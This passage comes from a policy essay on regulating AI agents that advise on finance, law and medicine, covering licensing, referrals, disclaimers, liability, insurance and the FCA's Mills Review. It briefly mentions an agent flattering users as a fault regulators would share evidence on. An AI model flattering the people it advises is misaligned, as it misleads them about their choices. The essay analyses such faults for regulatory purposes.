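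Professional bodies deal with a similar problem when someone has two qualifications. If a solicitor who is also an accountant steals from a client, the dishonesty concerns both professions, while a mistake about a filing deadline may concern only one. Boards could sort an agent's faults in the same way. An out-of-date tax rate would justify stopping the agent's tax advice until the provider corrected it. Evidence of flattery should go to every board that had licensed the agent, so that each could retest it within days.

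When an agent advises in many fields, regulators of finance, law and medicine would have to share findings quickly and agree on what kind of fault they are looking at. They may not know at first, and until they do, each board would have to choose between suspending an agent that may be safe in its field and leaving a dangerous one in service. Some faults are confined to one field, but the worst are likely to cross fields.

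### What people would lose

Only 9% of UK consumers use traditional financial advice, according to Mills, and more have tried AI, though estimates vary widely. ITPro's *FCA recommends expanded powers to boost financial services AI regulation* cites a 2025 index in which 56% of adults, or about 28 million people, said they had used AI for financial advice in the previous twelve months. In the FCA's April 2026 survey, only about 16% used AI for at least one personal finance task, probably because the two surveys counted different things.

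The index implies a population of 50 million adults. Even on the lower estimate, AI reaches 16% of them (8 million), nearly twice the 9% (4.5 million) that traditional advisers reach. A licensing rule strict enough to drive general-purpose agents out of finance would therefore affect more people than the advice profession serves.

TheCityUK, which represents UK financial services, says in *Our response to the FCA AI in retail financial services review* (2026) that AI offering cheap support at any hour could materially narrow the advice gap. But Greg Davies, head of behavioural finance at Oxford Risk, says the gap won't close by "giving everyone a plausible-sounding chatbot", according to International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*. He thinks AI improves outcomes only if its makers build it around a genuine understanding of the client.

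Davies is right that access to a chatbot is not the same as access to good advice, but the people who need help may be choosing between the chatbot and nothing. A Dots subscription costs $240 a year, less than many lawyers charge for an hour, and the father could use it for all four of his questions.

Whether licensing is worth the loss of access depends mostly on how much a mistake costs. Suppose good advice from a service is worth £400 to a user and bad advice costs the user £2,000. Without a licence, the service gives bad advice to 10% of users, so the average user gains £160. With a licence, only 4% get bad advice but everybody pays £50 more, so the average gain rises to £254. Some users will leave because of the higher price. If they go without advice, licensing still increases the total gain as long as at least 63% of users stay.

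| Cost of one piece of bad advice | Average gain without a licence | Average gain with a licence | Share of users who must stay for licensing to help overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| £500 | £310 | £314 | 99% |
| £2,000 | £160 | £254 | 63% |
| £5,000 | A loss of £140 | £134 | Any share |

The figures are invented, and an average doesn't show when one person loses everything. They still support Arrow's point that the case for a licence depends on what happens when customers choose wrongly. A licence for budgeting tips would almost certainly do more harm than good, but one for advice on splitting a £300,000 pension is much easier to defend, even if it means turning many users away. The fifth premise is therefore true of only some questions, and a single licence for everything the agent says would be a mistake.

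### Fair competition

Licensed firms object to competing with companies that don't need a licence. Maria Fritzsche of PIMFA, a trade association for wealth managers and financial advisers, wants the review of the regulatory perimeter to keep "a level playing field for regulated firms", International Adviser reports. The law firm TLT similarly says in *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* that a general-purpose service may narrow a consumer's options or recommend a course of action outside a traditional financial relationship, while regulated firms have obligations that it doesn't.

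Established firms usually stand to gain from this argument, and being undercut is not an injustice in itself. Customers benefit if software does the same work equally well for less. The complaint is stronger if the software is cheap because somebody else pays for its mistakes.

A licensed service might spend £40 per client each year on testing, records, insurance and handling complaints. An unlicensed agent that spends nothing on these can charge £40 less. If it also gives one client in a hundred advice that costs them £4,000, and never pays compensation, that client loses as much as the hundred clients together save. Over time, the licensed service will lose customers or ask for lighter duties, and neither would help people who are given bad pension plans.

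This is a good argument for making the agent's provider pay for the harm it causes. It is a weaker argument for requiring a licence, since a duty to compensate clients would also remove the £40 advantage.

### Handing the question to somebody licensed

An agent could handle a regulated question by referring the user to a licensed service and, with his consent, passing on the relevant facts. OpenAI's usage policy points in this direction by allowing tailored legal advice, and other advice that requires a licence, only if a licensed professional is appropriately involved. But a usage policy mainly binds the people who use the product. If the father asks for a settlement plan and the agent writes one, he may be the one who has broken the rules.

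If the handover works, he gets an adviser who owes him duties and whom he can complain about. But the advice gap suggests that many people can't find or afford a licensed service. Mills recommends that the FCA help develop a public-interest AI service to improve people's financial capability. That service might answer some of the simpler questions, but it would not advise on custody.

The mixed sentence is a problem here too. If the agent sends the house to a lawyer and the pension to a financial adviser, the father again has to reconcile their answers himself. Firms could also start paying for handovers, and a law firm that pays for referrals would benefit if the agent decided that nearly everything was a legal question.

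### Refusals and disclaimers

A disclaimer is the cheapest remedy, and the FCA has asked AI providers for one. The evidence that disclaimers work is mixed. Chatbots commonly carry warnings that they can make mistakes, and most of the younger investors in the FCA's July survey knew that they can, yet many still thought the information was regulated. They may have learnt only what the warnings contained. If so, a clear statement that the ombudsman can't help might correct the belief that the information is regulated. But the survey can't show that investors learnt about chatbots' mistakes from the warnings, and people who know that a tool is fallible use it anyway.

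Safety messages are also unreliable when the model controls whether they appear, as ChatGPT Health's erratic crisis messages showed. A provider can have ordinary software add the messages instead, but that software then needs to detect the subject of the conversation.

Refusals would prevent more harm than disclaimers, but they would also withhold useful advice. An agent that refused every question about medicine would never misjudge a dose, but it would fail to warn someone that a new pill is dangerous with alcohol. It would be better to limit the agent's actions. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, reported on 30 November that the FCA wants clear limits on agents to protect consumers. According to Albu, the FCA also expects providers to support their disclaimers with operational safeguards. A rule that the agent may never move more than £1,000 without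 asking would work whether the payment was for a lawyer, a fund or a pharmacy.

### A duty of care or loyalty

Legislators could instead impose a general duty on every company that offers a personal agent. The law professor Jack Balkin proposed a similar duty for online companies in 2016. He called them "information fiduciaries" and argued that they should not use what they know about people against those people's interests. Such a duty of loyalty would suit agents well in one respect, because it covers a whole conversation without sorting it into professions. Under it, a provider could not let a fund company pay to influence the answer about the father's pension.

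Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that such a duty fits badly with companies that make money by holding users' attention and selling it to advertisers. Their objection applies less to an agent funded by subscriptions, though its provider might add advertising later. The bigger weakness is that loyalty does not prevent incompetence. An agent with no conflict of interest can still tell the father to give up a house he should have kept.

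A duty of care would cover that mistake, but a court would then have to decide what counts as careful advice about a divorce. It would probably borrow the standards of lawyers and financial advisers. So the duty would bring back much of the content of professional regulation without the examination or the licence, and a claimant could rely on it only after the harm had occurred.

### Liability with compulsory insurance

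In 2020 the European Parliament recommended that operators of high-risk AI systems be required to carry insurance and be strictly liable, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if they had taken care. The proposal never became law. The Cicero Institute's model bill for medical AI also requires insurance, but as a condition of a licence.

Insurance is attractive because an insurer that might have to pay out millions has a reason to test the agent first, charge more for risky uses and refuse to cover the worst ones. The insurer doesn't need to know whether a piece of advice is legal or financial if either could lead to a claim.

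But a single fault can produce thousands of claims, and the limits in an insurance policy may leave most of them unpaid. The father would also have to show that the advice caused his loss. His wife might never have accepted a different settlement, and a judge might have ordered the same one. He probably would not sue at all over a loss of a few hundred pounds. The provider of an agent that cost a million people £200 each could therefore escape liability unless a regulator acted or those people brought a class action.

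### Product safety

Liability under product law depends on whether a company's product was defective, so nobody has to decide whether a program can practise a profession. The European Union's revised product liability directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly treats software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

The directive covers death, physical injury, recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, but not purely financial loss. If the father lived in an EU country and the agent's advice about sleeping pills led him to crash his car, he might have a claim under the directive, but he could not use it to recover £100,000 of his pension lost because of the same conversation. Product safety is therefore a promising way to deal with medical advice, but a poor one for finance and most legal work.

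### Consumer protection

Consumer law already covers developers that professional regulators can't reach. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported later that month that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The inquiry seems to concern safety in general, not professional advice, and may not lead to charges.

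In 2024 the FTC announced a settlement with DoNotPay, which had sold what it called a robot lawyer. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the product worked as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. The case concerned what the company claimed about its product. A company that makes no such claim is harder to accuse of deception, especially if it gives an accurate disclaimer.

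Unfairness is the more useful charge for bad advice. Under US law, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The father's lost pension is a substantial injury. The provider would argue that he could have avoided it by hiring a lawyer, and that millions of other users benefit. The FTC would have a fair reply if the provider knew of a cheap correction and didn't make it, but it would have to prove this separately in each case.

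In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can enforce consumer law without going to court first. Lewis Silkin reports that it published guidance on 9 March 2026 for businesses that use AI agents. Mills proposes eventually giving the FCA and other sectoral regulators the same powers. A regulator that understands pensions could then decide whether an agent's pension advice had treated people unfairly, even if the provider was outside the regulatory perimeter.

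### Designated activities and critical third parties

Mills also proposes using two existing powers in UK financial law. Under the designated activities regime, the Treasury can select an activity and let the FCA make rules for anyone who carries it out, without requiring full authorisation. For example, the Treasury could designate the activity of recommending particular pensions through a general-purpose agent. The FCA might then require providers to keep records, disclose any payments from fund companies and offer compensation.

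This is the closest alternative to a licence, and probably the best one for finance, because it regulates only the part of the agent's work that causes concern. Providers wouldn't have to pass an entry test, so bad ones could start at once and the FCA would have to catch them later. The decision also belongs to the Treasury. Financial rules wouldn't cover advice on child custody or sleeping pills.

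The critical third party regime protects the financial system as a whole, so the father's settlement is too small for it. But Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026) reports that Mills wants the government to strengthen both regimes in the longer term.

The alternatives would leave the father in very different positions after a bad night's advice.

| Approach | If the pension advice was bad | If the advice about the pill injured him |
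|---|---|---|
| Handover to a licensed service | He can complain about the adviser who took over | He can complain about the clinician who took over |
| Disclaimer | He has had a warning | He has had a warning |
| Duty of care | He can sue if the provider was careless | The same |
| Strict liability with insurance | He can claim without proving carelessness, but must show that the advice caused the loss | The same |
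| EU product liability | No claim for a purely financial loss | He can claim if the software was defective |
| Consumer law | A regulator may win money for him if the provider misled him or acted unfairly | The same |
| Designated activity | Depends on the FCA's rules, which could include compensation | Nothing, because the regime covers only finance |

### The FCA decides against asking for a law

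In October 2026 the FCA said it would not press for legislation on AI. The subheading of Professional Adviser's report quotes the view that this is "the appropriate proportionate response".

In the short term this is close to what Mills advised. He thinks basing the perimeter on activities is broadly sound and that most of the pressure on it comes from general-purpose AI, according to Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026). But for the long term he advises the FCA to seek the power to designate activities itself and to enforce consumer law directly. Both would need legislation, so the FCA would have to change its position to follow that advice.

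The FCA is relying on cooperation in the meantime. According to EconoTimes, it plans to work with the leading AI laboratories, industry and other regulators on a framework for agents, covering identity, delegated authority, accountability and how agents carry out instructions. It has set no deadline. It also wants reports of major incidents to include significant AI failures and near misses, which would give it better evidence. Albu adds that the FCA will hold a "policy sprint" on agents with firms, policymakers and technology providers.

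Lawmakers have a reasonable case for waiting. Dots and Muse are only a few months old, and a law drafted around them could be out of date before it took effect. The FCA can already act against a company that provides regulated services without authorisation. If it learns, for instance, that most harm comes from payments rather than conversation, a narrow rule on payments would be better than a licence for everything.

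But the FCA can't use guidance to move the perimeter or to extend the ombudsman's remit to unregulated chatbots. The father's hardest questions fall between finance, law and medicine, and the FCA, which regulates only finance, has little reason to ask Parliament for a law covering all three.
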